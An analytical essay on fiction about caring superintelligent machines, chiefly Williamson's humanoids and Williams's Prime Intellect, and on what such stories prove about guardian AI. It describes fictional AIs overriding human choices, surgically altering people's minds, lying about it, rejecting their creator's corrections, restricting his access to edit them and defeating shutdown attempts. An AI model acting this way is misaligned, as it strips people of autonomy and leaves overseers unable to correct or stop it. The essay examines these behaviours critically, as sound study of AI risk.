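# Stories of caring machines that go wrong, and what they count as evidence for

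## What are these stories supposed to be evidence against?

A guardian machine is far more capable than people and has the goal of protecting or satisfying them. Nobody has built one, but science fiction writers have imagined many. People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for decades about whether anyone should try to build one. The claim they dispute is roughly that a superintelligent machine, one that far outperforms people at almost any intellectual task, would leave people better off if it cared about them and guided them, openly or in secret.

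Both sides of the dispute use fiction. In some stories the machine's care turns out well. In others the machine is entirely sincere but ruins the lives of the people it looks after, and readers cite these as reasons to distrust the claim.

### The claim and its defenders

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is an unusually explicit defence of a guardian machine. Goertzel proposed a system somewhat smarter than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a very large number of robots. It would keep dangerous technology in check while humanity worked out what to build next, and it would be instructed to help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would be strongly inhibited from any act whose result a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of the act in advance, though this would still allow secret acts that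 no such majority would oppose. Within 200 years, it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

Goertzel rested the proposal on four factual premises and one about values. First, nobody can halt the advance of technology. Second, as it advances, small groups can do more damage with less money and less intelligence. Third, it will become harder for people to monitor and prevent such dangers. Fourth, a nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would very probably bring about a good future outright. The premise about values is that a permanent brake on new technology would be undesirable, so the nanny must be temporary. He thought the factual premises were likely but not certain. He did not much like the conclusion, since he described himself as a rebel who hates bosses, and he compared the nanny to government, which he considered offensive but necessary.

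Goertzel defended a limited version of the claim, since his nanny is temporary and only mildly superhuman. A more ambitious version drops both limits. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm described it as a proposal to program a machine to want what people want before it improves itself beyond human control. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. They accepted that this might be the only lasting solution to those dangers, and spent most of the paper on why it is so hard to specify what people want.

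The hope also appears in fiction. Isaac Asimov's robots, which first appeared in magazines around 1940, obey Three Laws: they may not harm people or let people come to harm, they must obey orders, and they must preserve themselves, in that order of priority. Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* recounts that well-behaved robots almost entirely replaced the older plot in which the robot destroys its creators, and that Asimov attributed the fear of robots to ignorance and superstition. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, an early book-length plan for a machine that would stay benevolent, included an appendix of relevant literature with a heading for fiction containing "FAI Plot Elements" (FAI is short for Friendly AI). Yudkowsky later gave the name "generalizing from fictional evidence" to the error of drawing conclusions about the real world from invented events as if someone had observed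 them.

Roboticists have since used fiction to generate rules of conduct for robots. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) drew such rules from a language model's memory of 824 works of science fiction, and marked them as suitable for research only. The first rule on one of its lists requires the robot to put safety and well-being above "efficiency or any other objective". The second forbids objectives that disregard the autonomy of the people concerned. Without the second rule, the first could permit what happens in Jack Williamson's fiction, where robots protect people by taking away their freedom.

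### Three stories

*Astounding Science Fiction* published Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" in July 1947. In the story, a man named Underhill who sells robots finds a new shop in his town offering humanoids built to serve people and guard them from harm, and the humanoids soon take charge of everything.

Roger Williams wrote the novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and self-published it online in 2002. Its title character is a computer with built-in rules against harming people. It gains control over matter, abolishes death and grants almost any wish. People interested in AI still read the book. In *my ai reading list* (2025), the Educating Silicon blogger describes finding it on the book list of Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI.

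*Friendship is Optimal* (2012) is fan fiction based on the children's cartoon *My Little Pony*, by the pseudonymous writer Iceman. In the story, an AI called CelestAI runs an online pony game and has the goal of satisfying people's values through friendship and ponies. It persuades people to move their minds into the game permanently.

### Two charges

Critics of guardian machines use stories like these to make two separate charges. One is smothering, which means protecting people by removing the risk, effort and choice that they value. A parent who keeps a child indoors because roads are dangerous is right about the danger, and the child is safer, but the child still loses something. A smothering machine may also be right about what keeps people safe, but it harms them by sacrificing other things they value for that safety.

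Value distortion is serving a narrowed or altered version of what people value, or changing people to fit that version. Muehlhauser and Helm imagined a very powerful machine built to maximize the satisfaction of human desires. It could probably satisfy desires more fully by rewiring everyone's brain so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground than by building a utopia around the desires people already have. A single person's preferences are often inconsistent, and satisfying one person can mean thwarting another. They quoted the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned against a future in which an AI ensures that "our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

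A single story can contain both smothering and distortion, but the difference matters to anyone trying to find out whether a real machine was doing harm. People whom a machine merely smothers can still say what they miss, but after a thorough distortion nobody misses anything, so contentment is no longer a sign that things have gone well.

### Some terms for weighing a story

A stipulated outcome is one that happens in a story because the author decided it would. When a train in a school arithmetic problem leaves at noon and arrives at three, pupils don't conclude that real trains run on time.

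A story's mechanism is the series of causal steps that lead from its premises to its outcome. Readers can check those steps even if the story is invented. Suppose a friend tells a tall tale about a man who put diesel in his petrol car and broke down on the way to his wedding. Even if the man never existed, any garage can confirm that diesel will stop a petrol engine.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation bears on a claim. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false:

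likelihood ratio = P(observation | claim true) / P(observation | claim false)

If a smoke alarm sounds on 95 of every 100 evenings when there is a fire and on 1 of every 100 evenings when there is none, its ratio is 95. Multiplying the earlier odds of a fire by this ratio gives the odds after the alarm sounds. Odds of 1 to 1,000 become 95 to 1,000, a probability of about 9 percent. That is a large increase, but a false alarm is still more likely than a fire. An alarm that sounded every evening, whether or not there was a fire, would have a ratio of 1 and provide no evidence either way.

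Lock-out is the state in which a machine's own goal stops its makers from correcting that goal. For example, suppose a manager orders a guard to admit nobody without a badge. If she later comes to change the order but has left her badge at home, the guard will obey the original order and turn her away.

Lock-out makes a mistake about values permanent, and it worries supporters of guardian machines as well as opponents. Muehlhauser and Helm imagined an all-powerful genie that asks for a moral code, enforces it across the universe and allows no revisions. Goertzel had an imagined critic of his nanny raise the same worry about adjusting its goals: if you want to do so "because you realize you made a mistake, it won't let you, right?" He answered that one of its goals would be to stay open to the suggestion that it had misread the others. He then admitted that it might misread that goal too,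 and called the problem tough, with no perfect solution. His final defence was that the alternatives might be worse. That is a fair reply to someone who demands perfect safety, but it leaves open how likely lock-out is.

### The stories as warnings

Of the three stories, Williamson's has the most official recognition as a warning. In July 2018, as the trade magazine Locus reported in *2018 Prometheus Awards Winners* (2018), it entered the Hall of Fame of the Prometheus Awards, which the Libertarian Futurist Society gives to fiction about freedom. The society's press release, *Corcoran's The Powers of the Earth wins Prometheus Award for Best Novel* (2018), traced the novelette to Williamson's lifelong distrust of "benevolent" but intrusive paternalism. The society's shortlist announcement that February, *2018 Prometheus Hall of Fame Award Finalists Announced* (2018), described the story as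 a cautionary tale of a society under "entirely benevolent AIs".

The voters were members of a libertarian society, and the lesson they honoured applies to an overbearing government as well as to a robot. Their vote is good evidence that people read the story as a warning, but it is not evidence of how a real machine would behave.

The word "entirely" matters because if the humanoids only pretended to care, the story would be about fraud. A believer in guardian machines could then dismiss it, since the claim concerns machines whose care is real. Writing Atlas' catalogue entry, *With Folded Hands*, describes the robots as "deceptively benevolent". William Stoddard took their good intentions seriously in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*, an appreciation written for the society. On his account, Williamson looked at Asimov's benevolent robot from a different angle rather than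 going back to the old hostile one.

Researchers also cite the story. In *The Veto Variable*, a preprint on human control over AI, Clark (2026) lists Williamson's humanoids and Asimov's world-governing Machines among the early depictions of machines managing humanity rather than destroying it. Clark grants that Asimov's Machines reach that position "in fiction and by authorial fiat".

*Friendship is Optimal* circulates less formally, and its readers disagree about what kind of warning it is, or whether it is one. On a forum for another science fiction setting, a post titled *Friendship is Optimal* recommends it as "a perfect example of what happens when" the builders of a god-like AI get one tiny detail wrong. On LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, *Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk* lists persuasive texts for newcomers and asks for additions. One commenter suggested excerpts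 from Iceman's story as subtle horror, a future that seems almost right until the reader thinks harder about it. The list's compiler wanted an appealing picture of the future at that point, so judged the story as a candidate utopia and doubted that people who were not fans of the cartoon would find it "inspiring or fun". The LessWrong essay *varieties of doom* calls the story "quasi-utopian" and uses it in a discussion of loneliness. People might feel worthless beside a machine that outdoes them at everything, and CelestAI avoids this by creating a custom circle of friends for each person.

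Iceman later wrote in *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023) that the story had not predicted how AI turned out. He was still proud of it as a setting for other people's stories.

Other recommenders are more careful about what they claim for fiction. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, in *what are some good books about ai safety*, listed novels and short stories after the textbooks, as works that "illustrate" misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. AI Impacts' *Fiction relevant to AI futurism* (2021) collects works judged "plausible or correctly evocative" and gives them ratings, which it describes as very rough, that combine realism, readability and power to prompt a useful intuition. A story can illustrate a danger by showing what it would look like, whether the danger is likely or remote. The forum post about "what happens when" builders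 slip up claims more than that, even though Iceman invented both the mistake and its result.

Sceptics point out that Asimov's robots are trustworthy because Asimov wrote them that way, so hopeful stories like his are no reason to hand the world to a machine. But Williamson, Williams and Iceman also decided how their machines would behave, so their stories of failure may be no stronger as evidence.

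## How do Williamson's humanoids turn protection into captivity?

Williamson's humanoids take over the small town of Two Rivers without attacking anyone. In the Astounding Science Fiction text (1947), they follow a single rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." The words appear on the sign of their new shop and on every unit's name plate. The magazine gave away the outcome in a line above the first paragraph, which presented serving and obeying mankind as good but ended "to protect—was to destroy!" The rest of the novelette shows how the rule leads to that outcome.

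### The takeover of Two Rivers

Underhill sells androids, an older kind of household robot, and he can barely pay his debts even before the humanoids arrive, because androids work badly. His own clears away a dinner that nobody has eaten, and he has to repeat a command slowly, at the right pitch and rhythm, to stop it. The humanoids run their shop with no human staff, and they know his name because they can read the business cards he carries. They offer every household a free trial, and one of them tells him that they have already eliminated human unhappiness on many other planets.

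The next morning a humanoid is waiting in Underhill's office with a legal form, asking him to assign his property to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for its service. Underhill replies that he prefers to run his own business, support his own family and take care of himself. The humanoid tells him that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, because people no longer need to care for themselves. Without threatening him, it suggests that he consult his attorney and leaves the form on his desk.

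Underhill's refusal makes little difference, because the people he depends on accept the humanoids. One of his three salesmen quits because his new humanoid says he doesn't have to work any more. A customer who has seen a humanoid wants her money back for her android, even though it does everything the guarantee promised. The bank cuts off his credit after receiving a very large deposit from the Institute. Two humanoids unload his next shipment of androids, because the trucking company has already signed itself over. Troynovant's essay on Asimov and Williamson describes how Underhill goes bankrupt and a bank that the humanoids now run seizes his assets.

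A shopkeeper whose new competitor has better goods and unlimited money could go out of business in much the same way. Nobody in Two Rivers has to be foolish or wicked for this to happen, and each person who signs makes it harder for the next one to refuse.

The first prohibition is sensible. Driving home in a rage, Underhill goes through a stop light into cross traffic, and a humanoid that is temporarily helping the police pulls him over. It explains that driving is much too dangerous for human beings and that every car will have a humanoid driver once the service is complete. Later the humanoids forbid his wife, Aurora, to cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces. They also forbid her to read novels, because novels are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. Driving and cooking can injure people, but reading a novel can only cause discomfort. The humanoids have widened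 the meaning of "harm" to include discomfort, although the wording of their directive hasn't changed.

Williamson acknowledges that people get something in return. The Underhills are short of money, and years of small hardships have sharpened Aurora's temper. Once a humanoid takes over the cooking, the cleaning and the children, Writing Atlas recounts, she has a great deal of free time. But early in the story Williamson shows what her husband stands to lose. As a boy, Underhill wanted to build nuclear power plants, and he likes working with his hands. On the evening the humanoids appear, he mends a sagging screen door with a diagonal brace and is whistling by the time he finishes. A machine could do this small job better, and a complete service would leave him no reason to do it.

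### Unhappiness as a fault to repair

So far the protection is smothering, and people resent it. Their resentment is a problem for the humanoids, who say they exist to increase human happiness as well as safety. Relaxing the restrictions could make people happier but would make them less safe, so the humanoids change the people instead. According to the Troynovant essay, when someone finds the protection frustrating, the humanoids operate on that person's brain to remove the impulse to rebel and even the memory of having rebelled.

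Sledge, the patient the reader knows best, is a gaunt old man with a heart condition whom Aurora has taken in as a lodger. He tells Underhill that he invented the humanoids on a distant planet called Wing IV, saw them make people miserable and fled. The two men build a device to stop them, but it fails. By then Sledge is so ill that he has to rely on the humanoids for medical care. When Underhill visits him in hospital, he is healthier and content. The humanoids say that he had a brain tumour, which made him believe he was their creator.

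The reader has good reason to doubt this. Sledge described the science behind the humanoids before Underhill had heard of it elsewhere, and a humanoid confirmed part of his account the next morning. If he did invent them, their explanation is false, whether they know it or not. A machine that cares only about people's happiness might well tell a comforting lie, so a lie wouldn't prove that it only pretended to care. But it would show that a guardian can be sincere about its goal and still lie about other things.

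With the operation, the humanoids also go beyond smothering Sledge and distort his values. He had understood better than anyone what was wrong with them and wanted to stop them, but after the operation he is satisfied with them.

As Underhill leaves, a humanoid notices him shuddering and asks whether he is unwell. In the reply quoted in Galaxy Press' *The Story Behind Jack Williamson's With Folded Hands*, he gasps that he has just found out he is "perfectly happy, under the Prime Directive", and adds that the humanoids won't have to operate on him. Then he rides home with his hands folded, because there is nothing left for him to do.

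In a survey of Two Rivers after this, almost everyone would say they were happy. Some would be happy because a surgeon had made them so, and others would only say they were, because they feared the surgeon. Underhill heard in the shop on the first day that the humanoids had eliminated unhappiness on other planets, and that claim may have been accurate.

### Why nobody can change the directive

Underhill nearly hits the humanoid in his office but sees that it would be futile. The units are only the senses and limbs of one brain on Wing IV, called Humanoid Central, which controls and powers them all. Smashing a unit would harm the brain about as much as a broken fingernail harms a person.

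The humanoids' brain is on Wing IV, 109 light-years from Two Rivers, so a unit there that sent it a question by radio would wait 218 years for the answer. Williamson removed the delay by inventing rhodomagnetism, a force related to the metals rhodium, ruthenium and palladium as ordinary magnetism is to iron, nickel and cobalt. Its effects travel instantly. They weaken in proportion to distance, whereas gravity weakens with the square of distance, so at ten times the distance rhodomagnetism is a tenth as strong and gravity a hundredth. Underhill, who once trained as an engineer, privately gives his wife's lodgers a point for every impossible thing they tell him, and he gives Sledge four for this part of his explanation.

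Underhill judged it correctly by the standards of real physics. But the plot only works if he is wrong, because the humanoids' control depends on a brain that can act in every kitchen while staying where no one can reach it.

Sledge can't change the directive because he designed the humanoids' brain to resist human interference. Other people had turned his discovery of rhodomagnetism into weapons, and the war that followed devastated Wing IV. He built the humanoids to protect people from one another. If a general or a politician had been able to rewrite the directive, the humanoids could have become the most dangerous army ever made. When Sledge later wanted to correct it himself, the same safeguard stopped him, because the brain sees a repentant inventor and an ambitious general alike as asking it to protect people less.

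Sledge caused this lock-out by being careful. He guarded against interference by the wrong people but did not ensure that the right people could still correct the machines. Theorists have since tried to work out how to build a machine that accepts such correction.

The only option left was to attack the humanoids from outside, so Sledge works on his device in the apartment over Underhill's garage. He had expected to pay for the work with royalties from his patents, but the humanoids have already stopped business in the capital, and his attorneys are closing down and have returned what remains of his deposit. The free trials that ruined Underhill have also ruined Sledge's lawyers, though nobody has singled Sledge out. Sledge, who is sick, must therefore fund the last resistance to the humanoids from his savings and a little money that Underhill gives back to him out of pity.

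The humanoids also have a reason to protect themselves. The directive doesn't mention self-preservation, but the Troynovant essay points out that a humanoid that ceased to exist could not serve, obey or guard anyone. They have also had decades to prepare. This makes Sledge's failure believable but not inevitable. Williamson invented both the physics of the device and the brain it targeted, so he could have let it succeed.

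### What Williamson had to assume

The ending depends on at least five assumptions, and Williamson gives much better reasons for some than for others.

Williamson supports the humanoids' unlimited competence mainly with their own sales talk. One tells Underhill that they are superior to people because they are made of metal and plastic, run on atomic fission, have sharper senses and, above all, share a brain that "never dies or sleeps or forgets". Those would be good reasons to expect strength and an excellent memory, but they are much weaker reasons to expect that one machine could run the banks, kitchens and police forces of many planets without a serious mistake. The androids, which drop the crockery, have the kind of limits that real machines have, but Williamson only asserts that the humanoids don't.

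The fixed directive is more plausible. Sledge's own discovery had been used to fight a war, so he had an understandable reason to put the humanoids beyond anyone's control, and a real engineer might reason the same way. But the story also depends on the safeguard working perfectly at the first attempt and continuing to work for decades, and Williamson gives no reason to expect that.

The third assumption is that the humanoids will interpret "harm" without limit. Williamson supports this with examples, as the prohibitions spread from driving to cooking to novels. A rule that covers harm but not freedom gives a machine no reason to stop at any of these. But the directive also requires the humanoids to serve and obey, and its wording doesn't put guarding people first. Asimov ranked his robots' laws explicitly, while Williamson shows the ranking only through what the humanoids do.

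The humanoids also apply the word "harm" strangely. One of them assures Underhill that they can't injure anyone except to prevent greater injury to another person. Yet they operate on the brains of people whose only complaint is frustration, which protects nobody else, so they must not regard the operation as an injury. They count reading a sad novel as harm, but not cutting away a person's memories. A defender of Williamson could suppose that the humanoids measure harm by distress. That would make them consistent, since a novel can cause distress and painless surgery can end it. But then Two Rivers is ruined because the humanoids measure the wrong thing, and a machine that was equally strict about harm but counted the loss of a person's memories and wishes would never perform the surgery.

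The fourth assumption is that people have nobody to appeal to. Williamson argues for this quite well. The humanoid in the office invites Underhill to see his attorney, but by that evening lawyers in the capital are going out of business, and the officer who pulls Underhill over is a humanoid. The humanoids never have to win a lawsuit or defeat a police force, because they have replaced the people who would have opposed them. Williamson only asserts, however, that the takeover has gone equally smoothly on one planet after another.

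The fifth is that the humanoids have no rival. The androids are no match for them, and all the units share a single brain, so no humanoid can take Underhill's side against the others. Sledge knows how to build such a brain and could try to make a second one with a better directive, but Williamson has him build a weapon instead.

Without any one of these assumptions, the ending would be in doubt. If the brain had made serious mistakes, Sledge's device might have worked. If Sledge had left himself a way to edit the directive, he could have added a few words about freedom. The first part of the story, in which a town hands its affairs to a machine, requires only a cheap service that is better than the alternatives and customers who like it.

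### Where the ending came from

Williamson explained the story's origins in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), which drew on conversations from the mid-1980s. He wrote the story immediately after the Second World War, when the atomic bomb had begun to haunt science fiction. It grew out of a general feeling that technology developed with the best intentions might be disastrous in the long run. The more specific idea came from an abandoned fragment about an astronaut and a robot. The robot could withstand gravity, extreme temperatures and radiation, and the fragment gave Williamson a sense of how inferior people are to machines in many ways. He wrote in his notes, as the story's theme, that the perfect machine would prove "perfectly destructive".

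Williamson also told McCaffery that, in general, he started with an abstract idea and then looked for characters and events to express it, and that he needed to know the ending while he worked. If he followed this method here, he had decided that the humanoids would be destructive before he thought of the free trials or the surgery. He said that once a story is under way, a writer may even choose the least probable event over the most probable one because it is unexpected.

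The bomb is a loose model for the humanoids, because its builders designed it to kill people, whereas the humanoids harm people by looking after them. In Williamson's account, both began with good intentions and had terrible results.

Williamson's childhood is a closer match. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Sonora, Mexico, in a house with curtains instead of a door. His mother was afraid of scorpions, bears, mountain lions and kidnappers. His father built a crib, and his mother apparently kept him in it long after he needed to get out and crawl. Williamson called it a psychological prison, but he understood why she did it, since there were scorpions on the mud floor. He said he had felt overprotected by people he couldn't hate because he loved them. This left him with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection", which he was certain he had projected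 into the humanoids.

This explanation is attractive, but it is hard to know how much of it to believe. Williamson said he saw the connection only when he looked back at the story much later, and he was replying to McCaffery, who had just compared the story to a child's rebellion against a protective mother. He had gone through two periods of psychoanalysis before writing it and still called himself a Freudian. He can hardly have remembered much of the crib. His account is therefore weak evidence of what caused the story, though it suggests why the ending felt right to him.

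A child outgrows a crib, and a frightened mother eventually lets him out, but people can't leave the humanoids' care because Sledge is locked out of changing their directive. If he had been able to adjust it after a few unhappy years, the humanoids might have been an unpleasant stage in history, and people might have looked back on them with some gratitude.

Williamson described the story's message differently to different people. In a 1983 interview with Tibbetts, in *Wonder's Child*, he called the humanoids a metaphor for society, which limits individual freedom more and more as technology comes to drive it, and said the story was about what he thought was happening. When McCaffery suggested that it applied to seat belts and to governments that protect citizens from themselves, Williamson agreed. But Richard Centner, a retired army officer, recalled a different response in a comment on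 the Galaxy Press article. When he praised the story as a portrait of tyranny with good intentions, Williamson seemed shocked, said "That's not it at all" and told him it was about the danger of misused technology. This is one reader's memory of an old conversation, but it is a reason to be careful about treating the story's libertarian award as a guide to what Williamson meant.

Williamson did not want people to give up on machines. He told Truesdale (1976), in *Classic Jack Williamson Interview*, that he regretted science fiction's loss of faith in technology and the future. He thought people couldn't save themselves without technology and should try to use it sanely.

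### The second ending

Williamson wrote the novelette without consulting John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding*, who accepted it and then wanted a sequel. Risingshadow's *With Folded Hands... And Searching Mind* dates the serialized sequel, "...And Searching Mind", to the March, April and May 1948 issues. It was published as a book, *The Humanoids*, in 1949. The sequel keeps the directive but renames the inventor Warren Mansfield. Williamson told Tibbetts that the humanoids in the novel remove the threat of interplanetary war but threaten people with complete mental and physical stagnation. They drug anyone who resists into a childlike state.

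The large new element is psychic power, which came from Campbell. He had become interested in the experiments of Joseph Rhine, a Duke University researcher who believed he had evidence for abilities such as telepathy, and he suggested that Williamson look into them. Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and for a few days was "halfway persuaded". In his interview with McCaffery, he credited Campbell with the idea for the novel's conclusion. The version he first planned was bleak, with the humanoids learning the psychic powers themselves and using them to brainwash everyone. Readers would see this tragedy through the eyes of people brainwashed into thinking they were happy.

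In the published novel, a scientist named Clay Forester joins the resistance, tries to change the brain on Wing IV and fails. By the end he accepts the humanoids, who plan to extend their service to other galaxies. He may have come to understand them better, or they may have altered his mind.

Readers disagree about whether the novel's ending is hopeful or grim. Kirkus Reviews, in a notice of a 1996 edition that included the novelette and the novel, contrasted the novelette's "chilling dystopian conclusion" with a novel that "puts a more hopeful complexion on matters". The Troynovant essay accepts that the novel can be read as ending in the humanoids' favour, but leaves open whether Williamson meant this seriously or as grim irony, like the ending of George Orwell's *1984*, where a broken rebel comes to love the dictator. McCaffery assumed, in a question to Williamson, that psychic powers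 defeat the humanoids. Williamson said that he had seen reviews from probably 50 newspapers and that no two reviewers had read the ending the same way.

The confusion comes partly from the subject. At the end of the novelette, Underhill still has his own mind, and readers learn from his terror what to think of Sledge's contentment. The novel ends with contentment that the humanoids may have produced, and the reviewers had little else to judge the ending by.

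Williamson's opinion of the novel's ending shifted. He told Tibbetts that the novelette had said the same thing more effectively, though he thought ambiguity was "not really bad". He told McCaffery that the novel's ending was ambiguous and unsatisfactory, and that he had tried to work out an alternative in another sequel, *The Humanoid Touch* (1980).

If Kirkus is right that the novel is hopeful, the same directive leads to despair in 1947 and to something better in 1948, so the directive alone can't be what makes the outcome bad. If the novel is instead as tragic as Williamson first intended, the two endings agree, but their agreement adds almost no evidence because the same man wrote both. Either way, the change between July 1947 and May 1948 was that an editor had recommended some books about telepathy, not that anyone had learned more about how a guardian machine would behave.

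## How does Prime Intellect obey its rules and still take away what people value?

Unlike Williamson's humanoids, which forbid people to drive, cook or read novels, Prime Intellect forbids almost nothing. The computer in Roger Williams's novel gives people nearly anything they ask for. After almost six centuries of this, its maker and the first patient it saved argue with it until it crashes. The book contains extreme sex and violence, most of which is unrelated to how the machine fails.

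### The laws and the first refusal

In Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a computer scientist named Lawrence builds a series of talking computers called Intellects and gives them Asimov's Three Laws, which put protecting people first, obeying them second and self-preservation third. One Intellect explains to a reporter that an owner's orders outrank a stranger's, but the First Law protects everyone equally. If Lawrence were drowning half a mile from shore and a convicted murderer a quarter of a mile out, the machine would save the murderer, because that rescue would be more likely to succeed.

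Lawrence expects the military to want his software without the laws. He keeps the source code secret and lets the laws become entangled in the huge table of associations that makes up the machine's mind, so removing the laws would probably also destroy its ability to speak or reason. Sledge took much the same precaution with the humanoids. Unlike Sledge, Lawrence keeps access to the machine's mind through a program called the Debugger, which lets him inspect the links between its concepts and force it to accept new ones.

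The first real test of the laws governing Prime Intellect, the largest of the series, comes when a man with a rifle opens fire in a television studio. He hits the monitor that displays the machine's face, and Lawrence, its designer, escapes. Afterwards Prime Intellect refuses to appear if Lawrence goes back on stage. When he says he will make it an order, it answers that it cannot obey. Lawrence is annoyed but also delighted, because the duty to protect him has overridden the duty to obey him, as he intended. He considers using the Debugger to delete its association between live television and snipers, but he is too proud of the machine to interfere.

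This is a small case of smothering. Lawrence understands and accepts the risk. He also comes to believe that the military planted the gunman to test the First Law, and that the man never meant to kill him. If he is right, the machine is protecting him from a danger that doesn't exist, and he can't order it to stop. He can only persuade it that he is safe or edit its mind.

### The rejected limit

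ChipTec, the company that paid for Prime Intellect, decides to shut it down in two months because it has no practical use, so the machine looks for one. Its processors communicate through the Correlation Effect, a fictional phenomenon that sends signals instantly between two points without crossing the space between them. Lawrence shows it classified test data, and it works out a new physics in less than a minute that lets it move matter at will. It makes a briefcase float, sends a furious military adviser back to another building, and announces that it will explore the nearby terrain.

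Lawrence opens the Debugger and tries to add three limits to the First Law. Each would class a new kind of act as a severity-two violation. Severity one, the most serious, is directly causing a death.

- Altering a person's position, composition or any other characteristic without permission. The machine accepts this.
- Interpreting the contents of a person's mind in order to understand or predict what the person will do. The machine accepts this too.
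- Using any technology to manipulate a person's environment without permission. There is a pause, and then the machine rejects it because of an existing First Law conflict.

Lawrence checks the machine's registers and finds it acting under an enormous First Law compulsion. Then he remembers there is a hospital less than two kilometres away. A nurse there has just given Caroline Hubert, who is 106 and full of tumours, an overdose of morphine. Her chart overstated her tolerance because another nurse, AnneMarie Davis, had been stealing Caroline's drugs. Prime Intellect has found Caroline with her heart stopped. The First Law forbids it to let her die through inaction, and a rule against manipulating her surroundings would get in the way of saving her.

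It is odd that Prime Intellect accepts the limit on altering people but not the one on their surroundings, because its rescue of Caroline violates the first more directly. It squeezes her heart, strips the morphine from her brain and removes her tumours, all without asking. Timing is the better explanation. Lawrence may have added the earlier limits before the machine found Caroline, and proposed the limit on surroundings while it was treating her. If so, he might have succeeded by speaking a few minutes sooner. Another possibility is that a severity-two violation gives way when the alternative is a death, but then the machine could have accepted the limit on surroundings too and overridden it in the same way. Williams doesn't settle the point.

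The refusal is a lock-out even though nothing has malfunctioned. The machine judges the correction by the goal it already has, and finds it dangerous. It will judge later corrections the same way, and because a machine this powerful is nearly always protecting somebody, it will nearly always have a reason to refuse. It soon restricts Lawrence's access to the Debugger, so that he can inspect its mind but not alter it. In his later essay on the novel, *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams called this a "Second Law lock-out". The machine no longer obeys Lawrence as the Second Law requires, because the First Law takes priority.

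### The switch in the basement

Lawrence could still go down to the basement and trip the circuit breakers. He thinks this has a good chance of stopping Prime Intellect for the moment. He understands what might happen if he doesn't trip them, but he can't bring himself to do it, and Williams gives the reason as love. Lawrence has spent his life creating the machine, and he admits to himself that he built it to prove he could, not to make the world better. He also takes comfort in how well the Three Laws have worked so far. But the test that impressed him was Prime Intellect's refusal to go on television, at a time when it could do little except talk.

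Lawrence walks outside to smell the grass, and the chance passes. Prime Intellect needs finer control to keep Caroline alive, so it copies its circuits into spare silicon, making a metre-long block nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine. Two military men tell Lawrence to turn it off, but they are too late. One aims a pistol at him and pulls the trigger, but the gun vanishes without firing. The other calls in a nuclear strike, but the machine has already replaced every radioactive atom on Earth with something harmless. It has also learned from a medical encyclopaedia that Caroline is simply old, and that old age will kill everyone unless something stops it.

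Nobody touches the breakers, so readers never learn whether the machine would have defended them. Researchers have since used mathematical models to study whether a machine would defend its off switch. Centuries later, Lawrence tells Caroline that he would have smashed the machine if he had suspected how powerful it would become. She doesn't believe him, and the earlier scene in the basement, where the breakers were left alone, gives readers reason to doubt him too.

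All this happens so quickly because of invented physics. Williams explains in *Technical Background* that the story needed a universe that is itself a big computer, which a machine could learn to reprogram. Prime Intellect gains access to it through the Correlation Effect.

In Williams's 1982 outline, the step from faster-than-light signals to reprogramming the universe took a couple of thousand years. In the 1994 novel he shortened this to a few years, and the machine takes the decisive step in an afternoon. The longer timeline would have given people many chances to test the laws and change them. Williams said he didn't find the story's account of AI development very realistic, but several parts of the plot needed it.

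### Six hundred years of granted wishes

According to TV Tropes, a website where fans catalogue plot devices, Prime Intellect at first designs custom planets for people who don't want to share their land. It then puts humanity into a simulated world so that nobody can come to harm. The characters call this the Change and the new world Cyberspace. People there can take any form they like, and some become animals or give up their bodies. If someone suffers a fatal injury, the machine brings them back.

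Lawrence says most people are glad to be rid of pain and death, but Caroline, who is young and healthy again, is not. In the last chapter, she explains why by pointing to a tattoo on her daughter's skin. In Cyberspace anyone could add, move or remove a tattoo with a wish, which took no time and didn't have to hurt. Caroline has worn many sets of tattoos, but only the ones she will die with matter to her. "Nothing mattered," she says of her time in Cyberspace. "Not pain, not accomplishments, not anything."

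In Cyberspace, Caroline responds by becoming a Death Jockey, one of the people who seek out painful and lethal experiences. Death Jockeys sign contracts that hold even if they change their minds partway through, and Prime Intellect resurrects them afterwards. It lets Caroline choose far more than the humanoids would, but it smothers her by ensuring that none of her choices can do her lasting harm.

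Other people and other species also suffer losses, whether or not they share Caroline's taste for danger. When Lawrence built the machine, he defined "human" in a way that left out animals and aliens. Prime Intellect later found about four hundred worlds with alien life. There was a very small chance that their inhabitants would one day learn to do to people what it had done to them. Because the harm would be very great, it has made those worlds inactive. Lawrence has tried and failed to persuade it to restart them.

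The limit on reading minds stops Prime Intellect from working out which neurons do what, but not from stimulating a neuron that a person picks out. By trial and error, some people find their own pleasure centres and have the machine stimulate them as strongly as possible, which the Second Law obliges it to do. They never do anything else. AnneMarie, the nurse who stole the morphine, ends up like this after Caroline torments her under a contract with no time limit. This is value distortion at the person's own instruction, whereas the humanoids operated on people to stop them rebelling.

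### Arguing the machine to death

After travelling for about a year to find Lawrence, Caroline learns from him how Prime Intellect makes decisions. For each law it calculates a ratio, which Williams calls the action potential:

action potential = impact under the law of acting / impact under the law of not acting

Lawrence shows her the figure for reversing the Change, which is 4.6. Roughly, the machine judges that going back would do 4.6 times as much harm as carrying on. If the figure fell below 1, the machine would have to act. The figure was 37 before AnneMarie lost her mind, and her case alone cut it to about 12.

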